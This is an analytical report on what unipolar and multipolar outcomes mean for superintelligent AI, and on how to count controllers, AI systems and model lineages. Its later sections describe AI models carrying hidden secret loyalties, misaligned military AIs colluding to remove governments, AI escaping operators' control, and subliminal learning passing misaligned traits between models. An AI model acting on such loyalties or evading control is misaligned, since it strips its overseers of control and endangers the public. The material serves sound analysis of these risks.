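# What counts as a unipolar or multipolar outcome for superintelligent AI

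## Where the words unipolar, multipolar and singleton come from

In writing about the future of AI, a unipolar outcome is one in which a single actor ends up with decisive power over the world, and a multipolar outcome is one in which several actors hold power and none can overrule the rest. Forecasters use the two terms to sort scenarios for what happens after superintelligence arrives. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain, or even the combined intelligence of humanity.

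An "actor" is harder to define. A trained AI model is a file that an operator can run many times at once, and each running copy is an instance. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) gave the AI debate most of its vocabulary on this subject. In it, Bostrom compares making a new digital worker to loading a program into memory, and imagines the best-trained workers serving as templates for millions of new copies a day. Those copies might count as one actor or as millions, or the actor might be the company that runs them or the government that can give the company orders. A pole is one unit in a count of polarity, so people who agree on every fact about a future world can still disagree on how many poles it has if they count different units.

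Political scientists had long used "unipolar" and "multipolar" to describe how power is spread among states when the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced "singleton" in 2002. He later connected it to the older terms. Writers on AI now mix all three freely, although "singleton" describes something different from the other two.

### Great powers

Scholars of international relations classify systems by their number of great powers. In its 2025 report on "multipolarization", the Munich Security Conference calls a system with one great power and no rivals unipolar, a system with two bipolar, and a system with more than two multipolar, though writers usually use that last word for systems with at least four or five.

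A state counts as a great power mainly because of its capabilities. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) set the terms for much later work, ranked states by their combined score on population and territory, resources, economy, military strength, and political stability and competence. His criteria did not include obedience from other states. Great powers exist in what the field calls anarchy, meaning only that no authority stands above the states, so each has to provide for its own security. In the journal *International Security* in 2000, Waltz argued that a fall in the number of great powers to two or one changes how states protect themselves, but that international politics was still a "self-help arena" a decade after the Cold War.

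The United States and the Soviet Union were the two great powers of the Cold War. When the Soviet Union gave up the contest, the columnist Charles Krauthammer (1990) argued in *The Unipolar Moment* that only the United States had the military, diplomatic, political and economic assets to be decisive in any conflict it chose to enter, anywhere. Many other commentators expected power to disperse to Japan, Germany or a united Europe, China and a smaller Russia. Krauthammer did not think wealth alone was enough. Germany and Japan were "economic dynamos", but in his view they had stayed out of the conflict in Kuwait since the first shots.

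Krauthammer first describes the pole as the United States "at the apex of the industrial West", then corrects this to the United States with the West behind it, because the alliance acted only where Washington led. He did not count Europe as a player at all, because its governments had responded separately to the Gulf crisis. So even the founding text of post-Cold War unipolarity counted poles by who acted together and who followed whom, as well as by assets.

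Krauthammer chose the word "moment" deliberately, because he expected equals of the United States to appear in perhaps another generation. Waltz thought they would come soon. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, replied that unipolarity was durable and peaceful. They disagreed about how long unipolarity would last and how it would affect peace, but all three assumed that a world with one pole still had many independent states.

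The political scientist Nuno Monteiro made that assumption explicit in his 2011 article *Unrest Assured*, which gives a unipolar system three defining features. It is a system of states, so it is not an empire. It is anarchical, because the strongest state's dominance is incomplete and other states can pursue their own policies on matters they care about more. And it contains exactly one great power, which faces no competitor. If that power grew until it could control the external behaviour of every other state, the system would no longer be unipolar. It would be hegemonic, a hierarchy with one state on top.

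Monteiro also divides the remaining states by whether they can deter the strongest one. "Major powers" cannot project force around the world as the strongest state can, but each has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war against it. Monteiro puts every other nuclear-armed state in this class. "Minor powers" have no such chance. Monteiro says that such definitions are neither right nor wrong and that readers should judge them by their usefulness, a test that also suits every definition below.

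### The singleton

In set theory a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrowed the word for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency would have at least two powers:

1. It could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, whether the threat came from inside or outside.
2. It could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

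Both conditions are demanding. The first requires the ability to prevent *any* threat, so a government that expects to win most wars does not meet it. Bostrom notes that a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. Two singletons could exist in the same universe only if they were too far apart to affect each other.

Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows the agency to take many forms, and world government in the ordinary sense is only one of them. A democratic world republic could qualify, as could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. Shared values or a self-enforcing moral code could also qualify, if they coordinated the world's behaviour well enough. A singleton might contain a huge variety of people and groups with their own goals, as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might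 do so little beyond keeping the peace that people living under it hardly noticed it.

Bostrom says that all these kinds of singleton can solve global coordination problems, in which every party would be better off if all held back, but no party can safely hold back alone. An arms race is the standard example. Independent powers may see the danger and still be unable to stop the race, while a singleton could stop it. Bostrom also warns that a singleton could be a disaster, because if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, and there is no healthier neighbour to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees.

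Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, though a long period with many powers could come first. *Superintelligence* examines how an initially multipolar world might later merge into a singleton. Krauthammer expected the reverse order, with a unipolar world later becoming multipolar. In both uses, a claim about polarity needs to specify the time it refers to.

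### Decisive strategic advantage

*Superintelligence* adds a third term, "decisive strategic advantage", for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". An actor with this advantage could create a singleton. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that what counts as such an advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology that could have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. The entry adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. A state with a large nuclear arsenal can ruin its enemies and still be unable to rule them or survive their retaliation.

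Bostrom uses a small calculation to show how an AI project might get such an advantage from a modest lead. Suppose that the climb from human-level AI to strong superintelligence takes twelve months, with nine months to the "crossover", when the system starts to contribute most of its own improvement, and three more from there. One project starts six months ahead of its nearest rival. The leader has strong superintelligence in month twelve, while the rival reaches the crossover in month fifteen and, if nobody stops it, strong superintelligence in month eighteen. Although both were climbing at the same time for half a year, Bostrom concludes that the leader would have the chance to disable its competitors for good. A six-month lead is not unusual. Bostrom puts the gap between the first country and the second at one to sixty months across six strategic technologies of the Cold War, from the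 fission bomb to the multiple-warhead missile. The example's weak point is its assumption that six months of sole possession are enough to stop a rival that already has advanced AI and perhaps nuclear weapons.

A country can have a decisive advantage without using it to form a singleton. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured threatening or launching a first strike to keep the monopoly. The United States instead offered, in the Baruch Plan of 1946, to hand nuclear technology to an international agency in which no great power would have a veto. Stalin refused, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, and no singleton formed through either a first strike or an international agency.

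Monteiro classifies the same four years as bipolar, or as an unbalanced kind of multipolarity, because the Soviet army had unquestioned conventional superiority on the Eurasian landmass. Monteiro therefore does not count as unipolar the period when, according to Bostrom, one state may have come closest to being able to take over the world.

Bostrom brought the two vocabularies together in the chapter of *Superintelligence* on multipolar scenarios. In his unipolar outcome, one superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage and then uses it to form a singleton. In a multipolar outcome, society has multiple competing superintelligent agencies after the transition to machine superintelligence. The chapter contrasts multipolar scenarios with singleton scenarios, and readers have taken "multipolar" to mean any outcome without a singleton. According to the EA Forum's wiki entry on polarity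 (2021), international relations scholars use "multipolar" for more than two centres of power, while Bostrom's book uses it for more than one. A world with two rival superintelligences would therefore be bipolar in the scholars' usage but multipolar in Bostrom's.

Later definitions again change what is counted. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a short entry on a forum where much of the AI safety discussion takes place, calls a scenario multipolar if no single AI or agent takes over the world. *The polarity problem*, a draft from a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, asks whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, so it counts AI systems. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a singleton with a fairly stable balance of many AIs that compete and cooperate. In what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, the state that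 wins the race to superintelligence holds a decisive strategic advantage, and the AI remains under its operators' control. If one government owned two superintelligences and used them to rule the world, there would be two poles by the definition in *The polarity problem* but one under the dominance doctrine.

### The United States in 2000

The world in 2000 shows how far apart the older senses are. The United States was then the only great power by the usual criteria. Monteiro, using figures from the following decade, says it had close to half of the world's military spending and a navy superior to all others combined. In 1999 it had led and won a war over Kosovo against Serbia, which had no means of deterring it. Most scholars of international relations would call that world unipolar.

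The United States fails both of Bostrom's tests for a singleton. It could not prevent every threat to its existence, because Russia had enough nuclear weapons to destroy it. Monteiro lists "a chance at" a disarming first strike on Russia among later American advantages, but a chance of success does not assure domination. The United States also did not control the major features of the world. It could not levy a tax in Brazil or redraw the border between India and Pakistan. In 1998 it urged Pakistan not to test a nuclear bomb, but Pakistan did. Seven other states on Monteiro's list of nuclear powers could still have inflicted ruinous damage on anyone who attacked their homeland, not counting North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006.

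Some contemporaries rejected even the word unipolar. In a 1999 article, summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *A Superpower's Hubris*, Samuel Huntington argued that the unipolar moment had already passed without Washington noticing. His own label was "uni-multipolar", which the editors of *International Security* mentioned when they introduced Wohlforth's article. The two sides disagreed about how far ahead the United States was, but neither thought that one agency was making the world's decisions.

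The world of 2000 was therefore unipolar by a count of great powers, but multipolar in the sense that no singleton existed. A forecaster who says "unipolar" with the United States of 2000 in mind is predicting a front-runner that several others can still resist, while one who takes the word from Bostrom is predicting a front-runner that nobody can resist. A survey that asked only for the probability of a "unipolar outcome" would combine these two forecasts, even though they call for very different preparations.

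### What a claim about polarity may count

The definitions above leave four candidates for the thing counted, and most forecasts do not say which one they use.

- Controllers, meaning the people, organisations, states or AIs whose decisions settle what the most powerful AI systems do. Bostrom raises this count in asking how "large" a winning project would be, measured by how many people's desires governed its design.
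- AI lineages. A model lineage is the family of all models and instances that descend from one trained base model, and counting lineages avoids treating a million copies of one system as a million powers.
- Coalitions, when several actors decide and enforce jointly and none can profitably break away. Krauthammer's hesitation between "the West" and "the United States and behind it the West" was a hesitation about this unit.
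- Holders of capability, as against holders of control. A count of capability looks at who has the largest share of some resource, such as computing power or military strength. A count of control looks at who can decide an outcome and make the decision hold against resistance, and in 2000 the United States came first on the one count without passing the test for the other.

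## Counting the people, companies or states in control

Someone who predicts that "one country" or "one company" will dominate is counting controllers, the actors who decide what the most powerful AI systems do. To count them, a forecaster lists those systems, identifies whose decision about each would prevail in a dispute, and counts each controller once, even if it controls several systems.

The number of poles depends on whether one counts people, companies or states. Suppose only the United States and China have superintelligent AI, three American companies and two Chinese ones run all of it, and a dozen executives make the important decisions in those companies. This world has two poles if one counts states, five if one counts companies and twelve if one counts people. All three counts are correct, and no further fact about this world would make them agree.

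It makes sense to count a group as one controller when it can enforce its decisions on its members. If the US government can order the three American companies to stop training a model and enforce that order, the United States is one controller in any dispute about training. If the companies can ignore the order, they count as three. A company whose executives split into two factions counts as two controllers if each faction can keep its own data centres running. The count can also depend on the subject of the dispute, since a government might decide which countries may buy AI chips but let companies choose how their models behave. Forecasters who list states and companies together without checking who obeys whom will count some of the power twice.

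### One or many people, one or many systems

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which is about how to prevent AI from causing human extinction, Critch and Krueger (2020) count people and AI systems separately. They describe people as delegating tasks to AI systems, and they distinguish cases by whether one human stakeholder or several are delegating and whether the tasks go to one AI system or several. Their labels always put the number of humans first.

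| | One AI system | Many AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human stakeholder** | Single/single: a chief executive relies on one AI, much as on a trusted employee | Single/multi: a company runs a fleet of AI systems that serve one objective |
| **Many human stakeholders** | Multi/single: a committee from several institutions oversees one AI that distributes electricity | Multi/multi: competing firms trade shares, each with its own algorithms |

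Counting controllers makes the company with a fleet of AI systems unipolar and the committee with one AI multipolar. Counting AI systems reverses both classifications. The share-trading example comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which Critch and Krueger attribute to trading algorithms that competing firms were running at the same time.

Applying Critch and Krueger's scheme still requires deciding what counts as one stakeholder. A "single human stakeholder" may be one person, or an institution so well organised and united that an AI system could treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when an institution meets that standard. A government with a hundred AI systems belongs in the single/multi cell if its cabinet acts as one, and in the multi/multi cell if each ministry commands its own systems and resists the others.

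They also expect the single/single arrangement to be unstable. Once one stakeholder can delegate safely to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share of control. The creators can make money by selling copies, and rival research groups have reasons to build their own. The creators may also disagree about what to do with the system, especially if they never discussed it because they didn't expect to succeed. The number of controllers would then rise from one to several without any new machine, company or state. But this argument is about incentives, and a controller strong enough to turn outsiders away and remove dissenters could remain the only one.

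Shared control is also hard to count because the power to stop a system differs from the power to steer it. Critch and Krueger imagine an Alpha Institute that gives a Beta Institute some control over its use of a new AI technology, in return for similar control over Beta's. They also discuss committees in which any member can order a shutdown. A ten-member committee of this kind counts as one controller of what the system does, since no member can direct it alone, but each member separately controls whether it keeps running.

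### When the formal controllers are not the real ones

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI used its legal authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. The company's charter put the board in control, but the employees had enough leverage to overturn its decision because OpenAI could not run without them.

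Heads of state depend on other people in the same way. To seize a country, a leader needs soldiers who will follow orders and officials who will keep working, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. The report describes three ways this could give power to very few people.

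With *singular loyalty*, AI systems openly obey one leader. A president might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that follow the president's orders even when they are illegal. Parliament and the courts would still meet and would still have the legal power to limit the president, but no one would enforce a ruling that the president rejected.

AI systems with a *secret loyalty* appear to serve their official users but actually serve someone else. For example, the head of an AI company could hide such a loyalty in a model that the army later buys. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on. Until a crisis, the generals, the defence minister and the legislature would all seem to control the army's AI, because it would do what they asked. A forecaster who counted controllers the day before the coup would get the wrong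 number, even after reading the laws and organisation charts carefully.

*Exclusive access* doesn't require disloyal AI. A few people at the leading AI project might be the only ones able to use its best systems, and could set them to work on strategy, cyberattacks or new weapons. Everyone else would keep full control of the weaker AI they already had, but would no longer count as controllers, because a controller is someone who decides what the *most powerful* systems do.

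No one has yet taken over a state in any of these ways, so the report's case rests on what AI will be able to do and how well institutions guard against such a takeover. Secret loyalty is probably the hardest to judge, because it depends on how well some people can hide loyalties in models and how well others can find them. The report's suggested test for counting controllers is whose orders the systems would follow if two of the nominal controllers gave opposite ones. If the systems would always follow the same person, there is one controller, however many people hold office.

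### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has divided its formal powers among several groups. It filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board of directors. Its trustees are supposed to be independent and have no financial stake. A company belonging to the seven co-founders will receive a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither the trust's share nor the founders' share carries a right to profits.

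Ordinary shareholders will divide the other 49.9% of the votes, and Anthropic warns them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". They gain influence only if most of the founders cannot agree, in which case the founders' votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' share ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date.

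The trust appears to be in control if control means choosing the people in charge. It has already used this power. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston points to Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) traces decisions from the shareholders to the board, and then to the executives and staff who train Claude and set its rules. It notes that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. If control means running the company, the executives have it, and the two most senior, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are both founders and board members.

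A dispute would test these powers better than routine decisions do. Suppose the trustees want to cancel the training of a new model and the chief executive refuses. The trust can replace its directors with others who are willing to dismiss the chief executive. The founders might then act against the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He also concludes that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

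The trust's original design let a supermajority of stockholders overrule the trustees, and the required supermajority was to grow as the technology became more powerful, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. As late as June 2026, Fortune (2026) described the investors' ability to end the trust as the main difference between Anthropic's structure and OpenAI's. On Mowshowitz's account of the filing, the founders and employees are now the people to watch.

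So a forecaster could defend at least three answers: the trust, the founders, or the founders with the employees' support. The choice may not matter for a forecast about the whole world, because Anthropic counts as one controller as long as its internal disputes end in a single decision that the staff carry out. It matters a great deal to someone worried about power in few hands. Four of the seven founders are a majority, and if they agree, their 50.1% wins any ordinary vote. The employees' support also matters less if AI can do their jobs, a change that Davidson and colleagues warn about in armies and governments.

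### Companies against states

All of this assumes that Anthropic, or any other company, can carry out its decisions without a government's permission. Governments can normally overrule companies, so it seems natural to count by state. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that governments could lose this power.

Her argument starts from the small gaps between the leading companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, which has made their products fairly interchangeable. If AI begins to speed up AI research, and the faster research produces better AI, a lead of a few months will mean a much larger gap in ability. For example, a three-month lead makes a company's systems about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's if ability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

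A company in that position could gain power over a state in two ways. It could sell its AI to the police and the armed forces, which would need it to defend themselves against other AI. If the company had trained the AI to be loyal to its chief executive, the government would depend on agents that worked for someone else. Or the company could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened even the American military. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a small lead would grow this large, but only if progress becomes very fast at about the time AI can match human researchers.

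A reader named Linch replied beneath the article that governments were much more likely to partly or fully nationalise the AI companies instead, and that the executive branch would gain a great deal of control over which models the companies release and which goals they train into them. History and geography give this view considerable support. A company's data centres stand on some state's territory and draw power from its grid, and the police can enter them until the company has weapons of its own.

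The disagreement is mainly about timing. A government can stop a company only if it understands what is happening while it is still stronger than the company. Rapid progress shortens that period, and a company that keeps its best models secret makes the danger harder to see. A government that already relies on the company's AI for its own defence may have waited too long. But officials can act early without understanding the technology well, and a company that talks openly about superintelligence gives them a reason to do so.

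If a company overpowers the states, that company is the only controller, and a forecaster who counted only governments would miss it. If the United States nationalises its AI companies, there is one American controller whether the forecaster counts companies or states, and China's count doesn't change. A president and a few advisers might then hold power, and Linch expected nationalisation to create its own problems of concentrated power.

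Cotra proposes two rules that would make it harder for a company to become the only controller. Companies would have to sell to outsiders any model that they use internally, which is meant to prevent exclusive access. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, which is meant to keep the models from being loyal to one leader. An outside body would need to check that companies complied with both rules.

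### When the AIs are the controllers

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or operators did not intend. Such an AI may itself become a controller, but only if its decisions prevail over the operators'. If the operators can still notice the problem and switch the system off, they remain in control.

Critch and Krueger call AI "prepotent" if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of humans could halt or reverse the change, even if everyone agreed to try. They add that people might still be able to influence the direction of the change, so prepotent AI could leave humans with some control. The number of human controllers reaches zero only when people can neither stop the change nor steer it.

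Cotra describes one way that two governments could both lose control to AI. Each country's military comes to rely on AI for protection against other countries' AI, and developers everywhere train these systems in broadly similar ways. If the American and Chinese systems are both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to remove both governments from power, even if their goals differ. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, has such an ending. A forecaster who counts states would call the world bipolar before the takeover and might still do so afterwards, because there would still be two countries, even though the number of human controllers would have fallen from two to zero. The number of AI controllers would be two if either system could still abandon the deal and defend itself, and one if neither could.

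If China's AI systems escaped their operators while the American government kept command of its own, the world would be unipolar if only human controllers were counted and bipolar if AIs were counted too. Forecasters need to state whether they count AIs as controllers, because counting only humans leaves out a rival that people in that world would face.

Humans could also lose control without any AI gaining it. Critch and Krueger imagine companies that run without people and gradually outcompete those that employ them, first in finance and manufacturing and then in mining and forestry. If these companies could supply one another with everything they needed, people would have nothing to trade and so no way to influence them. The economy might then be unstoppable, although no company had planned this or could change the economy's course. A forecaster who counted only those who decide where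 the economy is going would count no one, so the world would be neither unipolar nor multipolar.Looking at the same world, a forecaster who counted every company separately would call it extremely multipolar.

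## Counting AI systems and model lineages

Asking how many superintelligences there will be, rather than who will command them, means counting AI systems. A model's owner can run many copies of it and sell modified versions, and a rival can build an imitation. The count depends on the rule for which of these are separate AIs, and no fact about the machines settles which rule is right.

Writers on the subject use at least three rules, often without saying so:

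- Count instances, so that every running copy is one AI.
- Count lineages, so that a base model and all its descendants are one AI.
- Count sets of values or behaviour, so that two AIs are one if they pursue the same ends or would act alike in the same situations, whoever built them.

### Copies, fine-tunes and imitations

A million copies of one model running at once are a million instances of one lineage. Counting them by their values is harder. The copies have identical weights (the numbers set during training), so they share every disposition. But if they are disposed to help whoever is using them, two copies may draft arguments for opposite sides of a lawsuit. If each copy wanted to keep itself running, their values would be nominally identical, but they would compete for the same chips. Counted by values, the million copies are one AI only if they all want the same *outcome*, such as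 victory for a particular government.

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a job. Suppose an army fine-tunes a base model to follow the general staff, and an insurer fine-tunes the same base model to settle claims. The two versions belong to one lineage because they started from the same weights, but they have different values if the fine-tuning took hold. They still share anything the fine-tuning left unchanged, including any secret loyalty that the base model's developer put there, so they could behave as two AIs for years and then as one in a crisis.

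Distillation is harder to classify. A company might train its own model, the student, to imitate the answers of a rival's model, the teacher. This report traces descent through weights, and the student inherits none from the teacher, so the two belong to separate lineages. Yet the student may behave more like its teacher than the army's model behaves like the insurer's. One could also treat training on another model's outputs as descent, but it would then be hard to decide which uses of those outputs count. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models now write and filter training data for other models and judge their outputs. If all of these uses counted, almost every new model would descend from almost every old one.

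| | Instances | Lineages | Sets of values or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million copies of one model | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 if all want the same outcome; up to 1,000,000 if each serves a different user |
| Two fine-tunes of one base model, one copy of each | 2 | 1 | 1 or 2, depending on how much the fine-tuning changed |
| A model and a rival's imitation of it, one copy of each | 2 | 2 | 1 or 2, depending on how much behaviour carried over |

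The number of instances roughly indicates how much work the AIs can do. The number of lineages matters when considering hidden flaws, because a flaw in a base model could be in all of its descendants. The number of sides in a conflict depends on the AIs' values and on whether AIs with different values have agreed to act together.

### Kokotajlo's ten minds

There can be a million times as many AI instances as model lineages. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made an argument based on this difference in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity.

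Because big data centres and training runs bring large returns to scale, Kokotajlo expects one to five companies to own the leading AI if there is no international coordination. Each company would run one to three of its smartest models, with a million copies of each. That makes one to fifteen distinct models, which Kokotajlo rounds to "basically 10 minds". If these models are superintelligent, direct the robot armies and choose what people read on their phones, the values of about ten minds determine almost everything.

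Counting ten models as ten minds assumes that a million copies of one model share the same values, and that three models from one company have different values. If those three were fine-tuned from a single base model, there would be one lineage per company and at most five in total. Continued learning after release would raise the number, because copies with different memories could develop different goals.

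Kokotajlo distinguishes the ten minds from whoever controls them. At present nobody can reliably specify an AI's values, so nobody would be choosing them. If developers learn how, the choice might fall to the chief executives, and between one and a hundred people would then decide the values that reshape the world. Kokotajlo would rather have everyone vote on the values. In all these futures, the same data centres could be running millions of copies of the ten minds, whether the number of people in control was zero, one, a hundred or the whole electorate.

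### One AI, a few, or a very large population

The number of AIs also determines which theory can describe them. The writer who contrasted AI monotheism with AI polytheism in 2026 further divides polytheistic futures into those with a few AIs and those with a practically unlimited number. Adding the singleton gives a scale of one, few or practically unlimited AIs.

With a single AI, the thing to study is its goals. Economics has little to offer here, because anyone who still owned property would keep it only as long as the AI allowed. With a few AIs, game theory applies, because each has to anticipate what particular others will do, much as three airlines on one route watch each other's fares. In a very large population, no single AI's choice matters much, and the useful question is which kinds of AI prosper and multiply. Market economics and the theory of evolution address such questions.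 The scale is continuous, so there is no exact number at which one theory should replace another.

Kokotajlo's world falls at two places on this scale, depending on whether we count its ten minds or its ten million copies. Game theory suits ten minds, while economics and evolution seem to suit ten million copies. To choose between them, we should probably count distinct sets of values. Natural selection requires individuals that differ and pass on their differences, so it can't act on ten million copies that never change. Game theory requires players with their own aims, so a million copies with one shared aim count as a single player.

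The number of distinct minds in a population could also change over time. If copies changed as they worked and those changes spread by copying, ten minds could become many more. AIs might also exchange parts of their weights, as bacteria swap genes, and after enough exchanges it would be impossible to tell one lineage from another.

### How different are models from different companies?

Kokotajlo's estimate assumes that models from different companies are different minds. If they are, their mistakes should differ too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. One of their datasets holds the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they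 had picked at random. Another dataset, from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There, two models that both erred gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

Common ancestry explains only part of why models make the same errors. In the Hugging Face data, two models of average accuracy with different makers and architectures gave the same wrong answer on roughly 40% of the questions both got wrong. Having the same maker added about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture added about 8. This increase for close relatives is smaller than the amount by which apparently unrelated models already exceeded chance. More accurate pairs of models also gave the same wrong answer more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for maker and architecture.

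In the strangest case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models. Judged by these answers, they are practically one AI, but outsiders cannot tell whether they belong to the same lineage.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms judged independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm ranked applicants with a language model picked at random, about 20% got none, almost as if those applicants had applied to a single employer.

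Agreement can mislead when models are accurate, since two models that are usually right will usually agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If they were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would give the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, they exceed chance by 14.7 percentage points out of a possible 34.7, which gives a similarity score of about 0.42. A score of zero means they agree no more than expected by chance. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

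Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from early 2025 or before into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Excluding models by the same developer removes many shared lineages, though perhaps not all, because a developer can build on another's published weights or train on its models' outputs. If the trend has continued, the most capable systems of different companies now make more similar mistakes than their predecessors did.

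Models also favour similar models when grading answers. One large model in Alibaba's Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model, made by Meta, 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the same material, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. Goel and colleagues found the same favouritism between models from different families that made similar mistakes.

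Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned similarity into a head count. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence related to another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. Kohli measured how closely each pair's errors went together and asked how many *independent* judges would be as informative. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the answer is

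k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges would hardly help, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 2.6 here. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, while the majority of nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with an expected count of less than one if their errors had been independent.

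This count also depends on the rule used. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on three tasks of this kind. When answers were scored only as right or wrong, the 32 models were worth about two votes. When Li and colleagues compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread among human labellers, the panel was as good as 2.3 to 3.8 people. When they measured how varied the errors were, the figure was 4.2 to 6.5.

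These numbers measure shared mistakes, mostly on short questions. They don't give a count of poles, because AIs that make the same mistakes can still have conflicting aims. The studies do undermine the assumption that separate companies produce independent AIs, which some arguments for the safety of many poles rely on.

### Traits that pass between relatives

Models that share a base can influence each other in a way that readers of the training data would miss. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it "subliminal learning". As Feng and colleagues describe it, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else. They then train a student model with the same base on the remaining lists. The lists don't mention owls, but after training the student often names the owl as its favourite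 animal.

One proposed explanation is that making a model more likely to output "owl" also makes it more likely to output certain numbers, because its weights link them. A student model with the same starting weights would have the same links, so learning the numbers would also make it more likely to output "owl". That would explain why the effect is strongest between models with a common base.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that saves compute by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small add-on to them. In their experiments, the trait passed on only with medium-sized add-ons, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Whether the trait appeared also depended on the wording around the question. In one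 test, a student model named the wolf 50% of the time when the opening instructions matched those used in training, and 13% of the time when there were none. The untrained model named it 9% of the time.

Feng and colleagues replied in November 2026 that Nief and colleagues had not tuned the speed of training separately for each size of add-on. Once Feng and colleagues corrected this, the smallest add-ons passed on the trait best. After training on about 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights could also pass on the trait, but it took vastly more data. The effect therefore seems real and seems to depend heavily on how developers train the student. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base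 models.

Two fine-tunes of one base may therefore not stay independent, even if they have different owners and different jobs. If the insurer trains its model on text from the army's model, the insurer's model could pick up traits that no reader would find in the text. The experiments so far have mostly used small models and harmless preferences, but *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which demonstrates the effect in models that also process images, notes that misaligned behaviour can pass on in the same way. A model distilled from a rival model with a different base would be less likely to pick up hidden traits this way, though it would still copy the behaviour visible in its teacher's outputs.

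### The same weights can act differently

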